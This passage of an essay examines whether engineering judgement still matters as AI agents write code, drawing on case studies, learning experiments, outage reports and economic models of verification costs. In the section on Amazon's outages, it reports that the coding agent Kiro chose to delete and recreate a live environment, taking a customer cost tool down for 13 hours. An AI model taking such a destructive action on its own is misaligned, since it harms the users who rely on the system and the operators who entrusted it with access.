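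Her co-author, the computer scientist Christian Mancas, added four technical requirements to the description. One was that the program would have a single user with exclusive access to the data. That one line, from someone who knew about simultaneous access, meant that two teachers couldn't fill the last place on a trip at the same time, so the agent didn't have to handle that case.

They then published the program on the web so that several people could test it at once. They don't say whether the testers shared the same records, and they don't report trying to make two changes collide.

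The two of them again divided the testing, which took more than 24 hours of work. Cristina Mancas tested what the program did, and her co-author examined the database design and the queries. They found many faults, including some that an attentive teacher could spot. The calendar control didn't allow birth dates before 2013, but users could type them in. The testers could also move a trip to the year 1, and the headings in a table of trip totals had shifted one column to the left.

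Another fault, closer to the ones in the ticket shop, was that the program accepted two identical trips for the same class, place and day. Mancas and Mancas had deliberately not mentioned a rule against duplicates, to see whether the AI would add one. Without one, a database can't reject a record that arrives twice, whether because a teacher entered it again or because a program retried a request.

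Mancas and Mancas conclude that almost anybody can vibe-code, and the teacher did get a largely usable program. But an expert contributed to the requirements and the testing, so her case doesn't show that someone can build such a program safely without expert help.

*Vibe Coding in Production* (Basgen and Frain, 2026) describes the other case, Emerson College in Boston, where staff used Claude to build seven applications that are now in daily use. One manages buildings and leases. Another lets student help-desk workers restore accounts and change access rights across more than twenty systems. Basgen and Frain acknowledge that they run code they haven't read. They treat it as flawed, limit what it can do, and have someone with a thorough knowledge of the operation test it repeatedly.

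The announcement of their conference talk, *How AI Coding Changes IT* (Basgen and Frain, 2026), calls the builders "two non-developers". They may not be developers by title, but Brian Basgen is the college's vice president for technology and facilities, and Frankie Frain is its assistant vice president for IT security and infrastructure. They also set up a standard environment with logins, logging and version control for all the applications. Someone who runs a college's infrastructure is likely to know that a change can succeed in one system and time out in the next, which is the kind of thing a non-specialist doesn't know.

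Basgen and Frain show that people who don't write code for a living can build useful systems without reading the code. But both know a lot about how such systems fail, so we can infer little from their experience about how the shop owner would manage.

They may also help explain the small gap Anthropic found between occupations. The US government classification that Anthropic used counts people who manage computer systems as managers, not as computer workers. Some of the successful sessions outside software may therefore belong to people with long technical careers, though Anthropic doesn't say how many.

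Expertise doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the message queues, either. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer with more than eight years' experience who used agents to do a four-person team's project at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. The engineer reviewed the agents' work on business rules and on the parts customers see, but an agent working on its own set up the message queues, which the team grouped with routine code.

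The engineer finished in half the planned time, and the team reports no defects after release. All 113 integration tests passed, which the bank required before any release, but the published results don't show whether any test delivered a message twice. The person who probably knew most about queues chose to focus on other things. The project's success doesn't prove that this was a sound decision, though it may have been, since agents often handle routine settings for well-known queues.

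### Learners may gain more speed

In trials of AI coding tools, less experienced developers seem to gain the most. Vilas Boas and colleagues cite a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which AI tools raised productivity by 26 per cent on average. The gains went mainly to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced developers working on their own open-source projects took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it.

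Those tools are well behind today's agents, so neither figure measures how much experienced developers gain now. Other results conflict with these figures. Cynthia and colleagues mention industry studies in which senior developers benefited more than junior ones, and an academic study that found no difference.

Larger gains for juniors don't contradict Anthropic's finding that experts succeed more often. A trial measures how much each person improves, while Anthropic compared how often people succeeded. Suppose a junior's share of successful tasks rises from 40 to 60 per cent with an agent, and a senior's from 85 to 90. The junior has improved by 20 percentage points and the senior by only 5, but the junior still fails at 40 per cent of tasks, compared with 10 per cent for the senior.

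The trials are also of limited use for the ticket shop. They compare junior programmers with senior ones, and the owner isn't a programmer. And finishing sooner doesn't show that a program handles a lost reply correctly.

### An experiment with the same shop

None of these studies gave engineers and non-specialists the same concurrency or failure-handling task and then tested their programs for hidden faults. The closest evidence is from experiments that varied the information given to the agent, without human participants. In tests by Mahmud and colleagues, the hosted models wrote much safer database code when given information about autocommit. In DDBench, short debugging notes greatly improved the repair of four timing bugs.

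These results suggest that a user who knows what to tell an agent can make a large difference. They don't show that real engineers would think to say it, or that a shop owner wouldn't get the same outcome another way, for example by asking the agent what could go wrong.

A direct test would have to separate knowledge of ticketing from knowledge of distributed systems. It would need four groups: box-office managers, engineers who know concurrency but have no ticketing experience, engineers who have worked in ticketing, and people with neither background. Everyone would get the same agent, the same one-page request for a ticket shop and the same amount of time. They could question a researcher playing a client with fixed views on matters such as overselling and refunds. The agent should also build the shop several times from the request alone, to show how much the participants add.

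The researchers would then trigger these cases: two buyers at once, a lost reply from the card service, a refund message that arrives twice, and a crash halfway through a refund. Fray and the crash tests by Mahmud and colleagues already provide much of the tooling.

Testing the finished shops would give one overall score, but noticing, choosing and checking each need a measure of their own:

- For noticing, the researchers would read the transcripts to see whether anyone raised the question of simultaneous buyers, and whether it was the person or the agent.
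- For choosing, they would compare the shop's behaviour with what the client wanted.
- For checking, they would give each participant several pairs of finished shops, one sound and one with a planted race, and ask which they would open to the public. Someone who guesses would be right about half the time.

If box-office managers did as well as the engineers, and both did better than people with neither background, the relevant knowledge would be knowledge of the business. If both groups of engineers did better than everyone else, it would be knowledge of distributed systems. If everyone did well, and so did the agent on its own, that would mean the agent already supplies the judgement.

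The experiment wouldn't have to be huge. Suppose 80 per cent of the engineers' shops and 60 per cent of the others' pass. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, gives

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

people on each side, or about 40 in each of the four groups. Detecting a difference as small as the one Anthropic found between occupations, 34 against 29 per cent, would take about 1,350 on each side.

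## Do engineers still acquire this judgement when they work with AI?

In most experiments so far, people who let an AI model write their code have learned less from each task than people who wrote it themselves. Those who use AI mainly to understand the code seem to lose little. It is much less certain whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have, because the evidence about them is mostly testimony.

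*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, a randomised trial with 52 programmers who were learning to write concurrent code. They used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Anthropic, whose fellows programme produced the study, describes them as mostly junior, although 29 had been coding for at least seven years.

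### Two tasks and a quiz

A Trio program starts simultaneous operations inside a "nursery", a block of code that doesn't finish until all of them have. The ticket shop could use one nursery to email Anna and update the seating plan. If the email fails with an error that the code doesn't handle, Trio cancels the seating plan update and passes the error up to the code that opened the nursery. A programmer who doesn't know this could write code that leaves the seating plan outdated every time an email fails.

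Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed a line every second while other functions ran, and the second was to write a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a complete, correct answer to either task. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on concepts, code reading and debugging, without AI. One question was about what happens to a parent task when an operation it started fails.

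The AI group averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz, and Anthropic reports about 67 per cent for the other group. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, though Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned that comparison. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a gap of 15.4 percentage points. The paper gives this gap as 17 per cent, and news reports often say that the group scored "17% lower", but Anthropic's own chart puts the group without AI at about 65 per cent, which fits the smaller figure. Both figures are in percentage points, and in relative terms the AI group's score was roughly a quarter lower. This discrepancy matters less than the uncertainty from having so few participants, as the reported effect size implies a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

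Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it had more mistakes to fix. Its median participant ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some were typos, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, a programmer who calls certain functions without "await" gets a warning, and the function never runs. To fix that, they have to find out how Trio schedules code, which the quiz also tested.

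### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six groups.

| What they did | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
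| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had the AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three groups averaged 69 per cent, about the same as those who had no AI, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged 33 per cent. Those who relied on the AI for debugging did worst and took longest.

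However, the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. People who ask good questions about concurrency may already understand it better, so the table doesn't show that asking questions protects learning.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed the tool itself. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) compared 78 novices who built a program by hand, with unrestricted AI, or with AI behind an "explanation gate". The gate blocked generated code until the user explained why it worked, and a second model judged the explanation. The two AI groups' programs worked equally well, but 77 per cent of the unrestricted group failed a later maintenance task without AI, compared with 39 per cent of the explanation-gate group.

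### Would a modern agent give the same result?

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks it is obvious that people learn less from a task they hand to a model, but he objects to the broader conclusions people draw from the trial. Half of the AI users retyped at least some of the generated code instead of pasting it, which took extra time and didn't improve their scores. He says the remaining AI users were 25 per cent faster. He is right that the trial is poor evidence against time savings from agents, which don't require retyping.

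He also wonders why the researchers used GPT-4o when much better models existed. A stronger model would probably have saved more time, but it might not have helped people learn, because they would have had fewer mistakes to fix.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a website. Some had an agent that edited their files, and the rest had a chatbot that gave them at most five lines of generic code at a time. The agent users finished sooner and built more accurate websites, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When both groups then had to add features without the agent, the agent users did only slightly better, although they had started with better code.

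Among the agent users, students who knew little about web programming produced websites as accurate as those of students who knew more, but understood their own websites less well. A manager who saw only the finished websites couldn't have told the two groups apart. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is also old by now, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current one.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) came closer than a quiz does to testing how well people check code. Its 35 participants, who included professional developers, wrote one short program by hand and another with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted faults in both, such as a reversed condition or an off-by-one number, and asked the participants to find them. On average, people found 11 per cent more faults in the code they had written themselves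 and finished 20 per cent faster. This is a modest difference, and none of the faults depended on timing. The paper also cites a study of 21 developers that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI.

The quiz in the Trio trial came straight after the tasks, so a later test might have shown a smaller gap. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested 55 students twice on their work. Students who had used ChatGPT got better marks for their code (89 against 69 per cent) but remembered less about the exercises. They scored 41 against 53 per cent immediately and 39 against 52 per cent two days later, so the gap hardly changed. But the test partly measured memory of particular code, and people can forget a line of code and still know how to avoid a race. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites a study of 69 children and teenagers in which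 those who had practised with an AI code generator did not score significantly differently from the others, either immediately or a week later.

Goedecke also argues that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if they finish more tasks. In his example, AI users learn 75 per cent as much per task, so they learn more overall if they do over a third more tasks. In the Trio trial, the AI group's average score was roughly 75 per cent of the other group's, but its speed would have allowed only about 9 per cent more tasks. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, the AI users recalled 77 per cent as much and had time for 47 per cent more tasks, so by this measure they would have learned more overall. The calculation is crude, since someone who half understands ten programs may still not understand locks, and part of every score reflects what people knew beforehand.

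People might also use AI differently at work. Participants in the Trio trial got a flat $150, were told to work as fast as possible, and had no reason to care about Trio afterwards. One wrote, "I feel like I got lazy." An engineer who will need the library again next month might ask more questions. But Goedecke himself says that employers pay engineers to deliver working code, not to learn, and engineers might hand more of the work to AI to meet deadlines.

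### Over months and years

The longest study, Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he or she looked for habits that AI use would probably produce, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among ordinary users after ChatGPT's release, showing this pattern one standard deviation more strongly was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or 6 per cent of the average gain.

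Yao found no reliable link among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among those who started in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a shift towards these habits was associated with somewhat higher team scores, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Yao suggests that people who qualify without AI mostly use it to practise more, not to avoid practice. That fits the Trio results, but Yao's study can't establish causes, and the timing of the shift in habits didn't closely match the release of the AI tools.

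A ten-week study of 32 students learning React, a library for building web pages, had similar results. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study*, students who relied more on AI to write and debug code got lower grades, but using AI for explanations had no significant link to grades. Weaker students may have relied on AI more because they needed more help with their code.

### Engineers who no longer handle incidents

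Experienced engineers already know how races and retries go wrong, so their risk is losing practice. Alex Palcuie, who helps keep Claude running at Anthropic, describes the problem in his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* He says that when the servers lose a cache of partly processed prompts, they have to redo the work, and requests and errors rise together. Claude misreads the graph as a sign of more customers and recommends more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times.

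Palcuie recognises this failure because he has seen it so often, and he thinks a new colleague would believe Claude. He worries that if AI handles the incidents, senior engineers will stop getting this experience and junior ones will never get the easy incidents that prepare them for hard ones. PagerDuty, which sells incident-handling software, also says engineers will lose the easy cases they learn from. The consultancy Great Circle (2026) adds that engineers who worked on a service last week may notice a small discrepancy that others would miss.

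The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about automated plants in 1983, warning that they depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand. InfoQ quotes her as saying that such systems are "riding on their skills", which later operators can't be expected to have.

Engineers plausibly acquire this judgement by dealing with faults. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) explains that engineers who have seen a type of fault before can recognise its symptoms and go straight to the likely cause, while newcomers have to work it out from first principles. But teams also write down what went wrong, and an agent can read those records. Experience isn't always necessary. Palcuie describes a colleague with two or three months on the team who used Claude to find the cause of a crash before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs.

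The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. After several clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that AI may not have caused the drop, because other things may have changed over the same period.

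Other results are more encouraging. Yao cites a study in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant still worked faster when it broke down than they had before they got it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI later did better without it than colleagues who had never had it. Junior lawyers didn't improve on average, and more of them did either very well or very badly. Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for engineers who handle software failures, so it isn't known whether they are losing skill, or how fast.

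### Where the next experts will come from

Today's engineers learned about races and retries largely by repairing faulty code they had written or inherited. They can check agents' work now, so a company that stops training new engineers may not notice a problem for years. A Hacker News commenter quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) calls it a "Catch-22" that using AI well takes experience engineers have so far gained by working without it.

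Some skills disappear harmlessly. Few programmers still write assembly, the low-level code that compilers now produce for them. But a compiler works from a language with precise rules, and programmers rarely have to check the output. A ticket shop has no such rules until somebody thinks of them, and the agents that Patel and colleagues tested missed most of the bugs that nobody had mentioned. If agents become as dependable as compilers before today's experts retire, losing this skill will matter little.

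Until then, agents could help people learn this judgement. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), ten developers described talking through their own approach with an AI model and comparing it with the alternatives the model offered. Claude Code and ChatGPT also have learning modes meant to build understanding.

Explanations may not be enough, though. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant, an AI "teacher" and a workbench where learners built, tested and repaired their own programs. The assistant group averaged 62 out of 100 on the test, the teacher group 50 and the workbench group 68, with wide variation between learners. Among the programs that earned credit, 68 per cent from the workbench group showed real mastery of the method, compared with 45 per cent from the assistant group and 32 per cent from the teacher group.

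This kind of practice could suit timing faults especially well, because engineers rarely see one in ordinary work. An agent could plant the double sale in a copy of the ticket shop, and a tool such as Fray could replay it until the engineer understood it. The agent could then remove an idempotency key or crash the refund program, and ask the engineer what had gone wrong. No one seems to have tested such training yet, and it would take up working time. Goedecke suggests that engineers may one day need to spend a fifth of their time studying their codebases, much as doctors take courses outside their normal work.

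## What do these failures cost, and whose judgement is worth paying for?

Training engineers and having them check agents' work both cost money. The money is well spent where failures are frequent or harmful, as in payments and medicine, and mostly wasted on a personal tool. The ticket shop falls in between. Any one fault may cost it too little to justify hiring an engineer, but it can share the expense with thousands of other businesses by using a platform whose designers have already dealt with the fault.

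### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week. In one of them, customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours.

The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for a meeting about the outages on 10 March. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) says the newspaper reported that Amazon staff had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents", and that a new rule required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that, according to the newspaper, someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting.

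Amazon disputes most of this. It says that the outages were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing a new approval rule, and says the Financial Times has corrected some of its original claims. Some later commentary, including Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, still treats the extra senior review as fact.

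Amazon also says the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one engineer's mistake spread too far. That may explain the size of the outage, but the engineer still had to judge whether the advice was sound, and got it wrong.

An earlier incident did lead to more human checking. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes a Financial Times report that engineers at AWS let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system in December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a tool customers use to work out their costs was down for 13 hours. Amazon blames badly configured access controls, which it says can cause trouble with any developer tool. It now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

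Neither account lists a race condition or an unsafe retry as a cause of any of these outages. The accounts are evidence about the value of experienced people in general, and only indirectly about concurrency.

### A race condition at AWS

The outage that hit AWS on 19 and 20 October 2025 did start with a race condition, and AWS doesn't attribute it to AI. It began in DynamoDB, a database that AWS runs for its customers. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a service's name into the addresses of its machines. One AWS program writes plans for the directory entries, and three independent copies of a second program apply them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the order of events:

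1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and started to delete old ones.
3. The slow copy reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The other copy deleted the old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in that region.

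The ticket shop has the same fault on a smaller scale. AWS's automation couldn't repair the empty entry, so people had to.

Engineers traced the problem to DynamoDB's directory entries within 50 minutes and restored them after a little over two and a half hours. By then, a second system had lost track of many of the physical servers behind the machines that AWS rents out. It tried to register them all again, but with so many to process, attempts expired before they finished and went back into the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system selectively. The whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours.

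So expert teams make these mistakes too, and the same company's experts had to get it out of trouble.

### Why a list of outages can't settle it

To find out whether AI makes failures more common, we would need to know how many changes people made with and without AI, and how many of each went wrong. Amazon hasn't published those numbers.

Amazon says one of the four reported incidents involved AI. That would be unremarkable if changes made with AI were no riskier than the rest, whether engineers used AI for half of all changes or only a tenth. If they used it for half, there would be a 31 per cent chance that at most one of the four incidents involved AI, and if they used it for a tenth, there would be a 34 per cent chance that at least one did. In The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common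 with AI tools, but it gave no data that would let anyone else check.

Outages can also become more frequent simply because engineers submit more changes. Orosz reports that Uber's heaviest AI users submit 52 per cent more changes than its other engineers. If AI caused that increase and each change stayed as risky as before, those engineers would cause 52 per cent more outages. Engineers may also give AI their easier changes, which would make AI look safer than it is.

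### What a duplicate costs

A rough cost model is more useful here than a list of outages. The model covers one fault, the late commit, where a request takes effect after the sender has stopped waiting. Three of the model's five inputs are made up for illustration.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a month (requests that change something, such as a charge) | 1,000,000 | Illustrative |
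| Share that commit late | 1 in 10,000 | Illustrative |
| Share of those duplicated without idempotency keys on every action | 61% | Li's LIMBO tests |
| Share duplicated with keys on every action | 9% | Li's LIMBO tests |
| Cost of one duplicate | $50 | Illustrative |

The monthly cost is the number of writes, times the share that commit late, times the share duplicated, times the cost of a duplicate:

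> Without keys: 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.61 × $50 = $3,050
>
> With keys: 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.09 × $50 = $450

That is 61 duplicates a month without keys and 9 with them, and the keys save $2,600.

The two rates come from four models that decided each time whether to repeat an action. An ordinary shop program that always retries without a key would duplicate all 100 late commits. The cost estimate also leaves out other faults. If each month the network also delivered another 100 requests twice, Li's rates for that fault would add $3,700 without keys (74 per cent) and $350 with them (7 per cent).

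Suppose an engineer needs 20 hours at $150 an hour to add keys and test the retries, which costs $3,000. The next table keeps the same rates and varies the number of writes and the harm.

| Program | Writes a month | Cost of a duplicate | Monthly saving | Time to recover $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reading list | 1,000 | $1 | 5 cents | Thousands of years |
| Small ticket shop | 10,000 | $50 | $26 | Nearly ten years |
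| The example above | 1,000,000 | $50 | $2,600 | Five weeks |
| Hospital medicine orders | 100,000 | $20,000 | $104,000 | Less than a day |
| Payment company | 100,000,000 | $50 | $260,000 | Less than a day |

If each duplicate costs $50, the work pays for itself within a year at more than roughly 96,000 writes a month. A hospital or payment company would need far more than 20 hours of work, but could spend a million dollars and still recover it within a year. The hospital figure averages many duplicate orders that a nurse would catch with a few that could badly hurt someone. Many people would object to putting a price on those.

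The small shop shouldn't spend $3,000 on this fault alone. An hour of advice on which card services accept keys would cost $150 and pay for itself in about six months, but the owner would have to know to ask for it.

The least certain input is how often requests commit late. If the rate is one in a million instead of one in 10,000, every saving in the table falls a hundredfold, and the company with a million writes a month saves only $26. A company can estimate its own rate by counting the timed-out requests that turned out to have charged the customer, and it makes sense to do that before paying for a large repair.

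Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. A thief who finds a race condition can trigger it on purpose, as at Flexcoin. If a shop has a one-in-1,000 chance each month of losing $200,000 this way, its expected loss is $200 a month, nearly eight times what keys would save. So it might be worth paying an engineer to look for races in a small shop's refunds and store credit, even if the occasional double charge doesn't justify the expense.

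The owner's calculations may also leave out costs to other people. If a second charge overdraws Anna's account, her bank may charge her a fee that the shop doesn't know about.

### Cheap predictions need someone who knows the stakes

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treat AI as a cheaper way to make predictions, and define judgement as working out what each possible outcome is worth. In their theory, prediction and judgement are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, as long as the judgement isn't too difficult.

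The timed-out card charge shows how this can happen. Suppose again that a double charge costs $60, a lost sale costs $15 and the card service doesn't accept keys. Suppose also that there are two equally common kinds of timeout.

| Kind of timeout | Chance that the charge went through | Average cost of retrying | Average cost of giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually lost | 10% | $6 | $13.50 |
| Usually charged | 90% | $54 | $1.50 |

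If the shop can't tell the two kinds of timeout apart, giving up is better than retrying, because it costs $7.50 on average instead of $30. A cautious owner would give up without knowing the costs, so working them out gains nothing. Suppose a model then learns to tell the two kinds apart. An owner who knows the costs now retries the first kind, and the average falls to $3.75. An owner who doesn't know them can't judge whether a 10 per cent risk is worth taking, and keeps giving up. The better prediction has therefore raised the value of knowing the costs from nothing to $3.75 per timeout.

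Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), separates two kinds of judgement from the skill of carrying out the work. Opportunity judgement is seeing that something could be improved, which is close to noticing. Payoff judgement is knowing which action to take in a given situation, which is close to choosing. Their model predicts that tools replace the skill of carrying out the work and always make opportunity judgement more valuable.

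In the simplest version, a worker keeps improving a product until they fail to see anything else to improve. Let γ be the chance of spotting another improvement each time, and M the net benefit of each one. The expected total is

> V = γM / (1 − γ)

Suppose a tool doubles M from $10 to $20. The total rises from $10 to $20 for someone with γ = 0.5 and from $90 to $180 for someone with γ = 0.9, so the more observant person gains nine times as much.

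However, this version assumes that the tool leaves γ unchanged. If an agent spotted problems well enough to raise everyone's γ to 0.9, both people would get $180 and the more observant one would earn nothing extra. Much of the disagreement about engineers' judgement is about whether this assumption holds. Judging by Patel and colleagues' tests, it holds fairly well for now, but better agents could change that.

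A tool makes payoff judgement, which is knowing the right response to each situation, more valuable only if the tool makes success more likely overall. But people put in less effort when a tool helps them. If an engineer trusts an agent so much that the two together make more mistakes than the engineer did alone, payoff judgement becomes less valuable.

Agrawal and colleagues also consider a team in which one person, such as an engineer, spots possible improvements and another, such as a shop owner, knows what they are worth. If the owner directs the work, the engineer has to report every opportunity. If the engineer directs it, they consult the owner only after a change has worked. As tools improve and nearly every attempt works, the two arrangements need about the same amount of conversation. It may then matter more whether both people take part than which of them types the prompts.

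Their recent papers don't all reach the same conclusion. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which one weak part lowers the value of the whole. Suppose a program's value is the quality of its code times the quality of its checking, each scored from 0 to 1. If the code scores 0.5, improving the checking from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.05 to the program's value. If an agent raises the code to 1, the same improvement adds 0.1. They conclude that workers' income can rise when machines take over only some of their tasks.

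But *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) allows for a future in which AI completely displaces routine workers while the most able people move to questions furthest from existing knowledge. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) shows how a top job can survive while the less expert job below it disappears. A company could therefore pay its best engineer more and stop hiring beginners.

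### What if agents learn to judge as well?

In Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb accepts that with enough data a model can, in principle, learn to predict people's judgement. He also admits that he didn't foresee how quickly coding would become a prediction problem. He still sees limits, because there may never be enough data about what a particular person or organisation wants, and what they want changes.

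He thinks an important part of judgement is deciding what to do about a model's remaining errors, including whether people should behave differently if it is right 99.99 per cent of the time or 99.9999 per cent. With a million writes a month, that is the difference between 100 errors and one. At $50 an error, a company might pay someone to deal with the 100 errors but ignore the single one.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that agents will take over much of the judgement that people supply in these models, and that the scarce resource will be the ability to verify what agents have done. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of having a person check the result, which depends on human time. The danger is in tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. An agent can write the ticket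 shop for very little, while 20 hours of an engineer's time costs $3,000, so the owner has good reason to open it unchecked.

They expect companies to deploy unchecked systems for the same reason, especially when other people bear some of the harm. They warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the models miss some of the same errors. In their account, pay shifts towards people who can verify the work and will accept liability for it.

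This is a theory, and its assumption that human time limits checking doesn't fit timing faults very well. Model checkers and proof tools do much of that checking automatically once they have a rule. The warning about shared blind spots applies more to noticing that a rule is missing.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had judged. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, are more optimistic that models can learn this kind of judgement from institutional records.

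Choosing between research proposals is harder than most of what the ticket shop needs. An engineer couldn't settle the shop's hard-to-predict choices for the owner any more easily than a model could, such as whether to oversell. If agents get good at noticing and checking, the owner's judgement will still matter, but there will be less reason to pay for the engineer's.

### What employers are paying for

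If experienced judgement is becoming more valuable, hiring and pay should eventually reflect it. The evidence so far is mostly about layoffs and workload.

Roytburg reports that Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January. The payments company Block cut about 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, and attributed the cuts to AI. Companies' explanations aren't always consistent. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the October layoffs to "culture", while a company memo cited the need to adapt to "transformative technology".

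None of these figures separates junior engineers from senior ones or shows what happened to their pay. To test the theory, we would want to compare jobs and wages at both levels in companies that rely heavily on agents and in similar companies that don't. Pay alone could still mislead, because employment can rise while wages fall. Gans warns of this in EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, since tools can make expertise less scarce. More people might find work checking agents' code but earn less for it than engineers do now.

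Some large employers also seem to reward output more readily than judgement. Orosz reports that managers at Meta consider how much AI each engineer uses when reviewing performance. Uber measured the effect of AI by counting changes and didn't mention quality. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that in about five years he might buy more agents and computing power instead of adding engineers. A prevented race condition doesn't show up in AI use or the number of changes, so an engineer who prevents many may look no better than one who prevents none.

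Checking seems to be taking up more of the work. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey for Undo, a company that sells AI tools for finding the causes of failures. The survey found that agents had sped up coding but moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. Undo profits from that conclusion, so the survey is weak evidence on its own. Roytburg also cites an analysis of 164,000 workers, not just engineers, whose time on email and messaging more than doubled after they adopted AI, while their uninterrupted work fell by 9 per cent.

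Suppose a senior engineer spends ten hours a week reviewing changes, and agents increase the number of changes by 52 per cent, as in the Uber comparison. At the same pace, reviewing them all would take just over 15 hours. If only one change in five touches payments or stock, reviewing only those would take about three hours. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that Amazon planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of its shop, which seems to be a similar idea. The savings depend on someone correctly identifying which changes touch critical data.

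### Paying once for many users

The small ticket shop would take nearly ten years to recover an engineer's fee. But 10,000 shops of the same size together make 100 million writes a month, as many as the payment company in the table, and would save $260,000 a month in total. A platform that serves them all can afford excellent engineers and charge each shop very little. Many small businesses would therefore benefit most from paying for the judgement of the people who design databases, queues and payment services.

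Database libraries already protect many users without their knowing it. In the crash tests by Mahmud and colleagues, 7 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's working database programs were unsafe when Python's library opened transactions automatically, compared with 31 per cent when it didn't. That difference came from the work of the library's designers, who hadn't seen any of the programs. According to Python's documentation, a future default will keep a transaction open at all times, which would extend the protection.

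But defaults can leave some operations unprotected. The library did not automatically open a transaction when a program added a column to a database table. On that task, 98 per cent of the working programs from the smaller, locally run models were unsafe.

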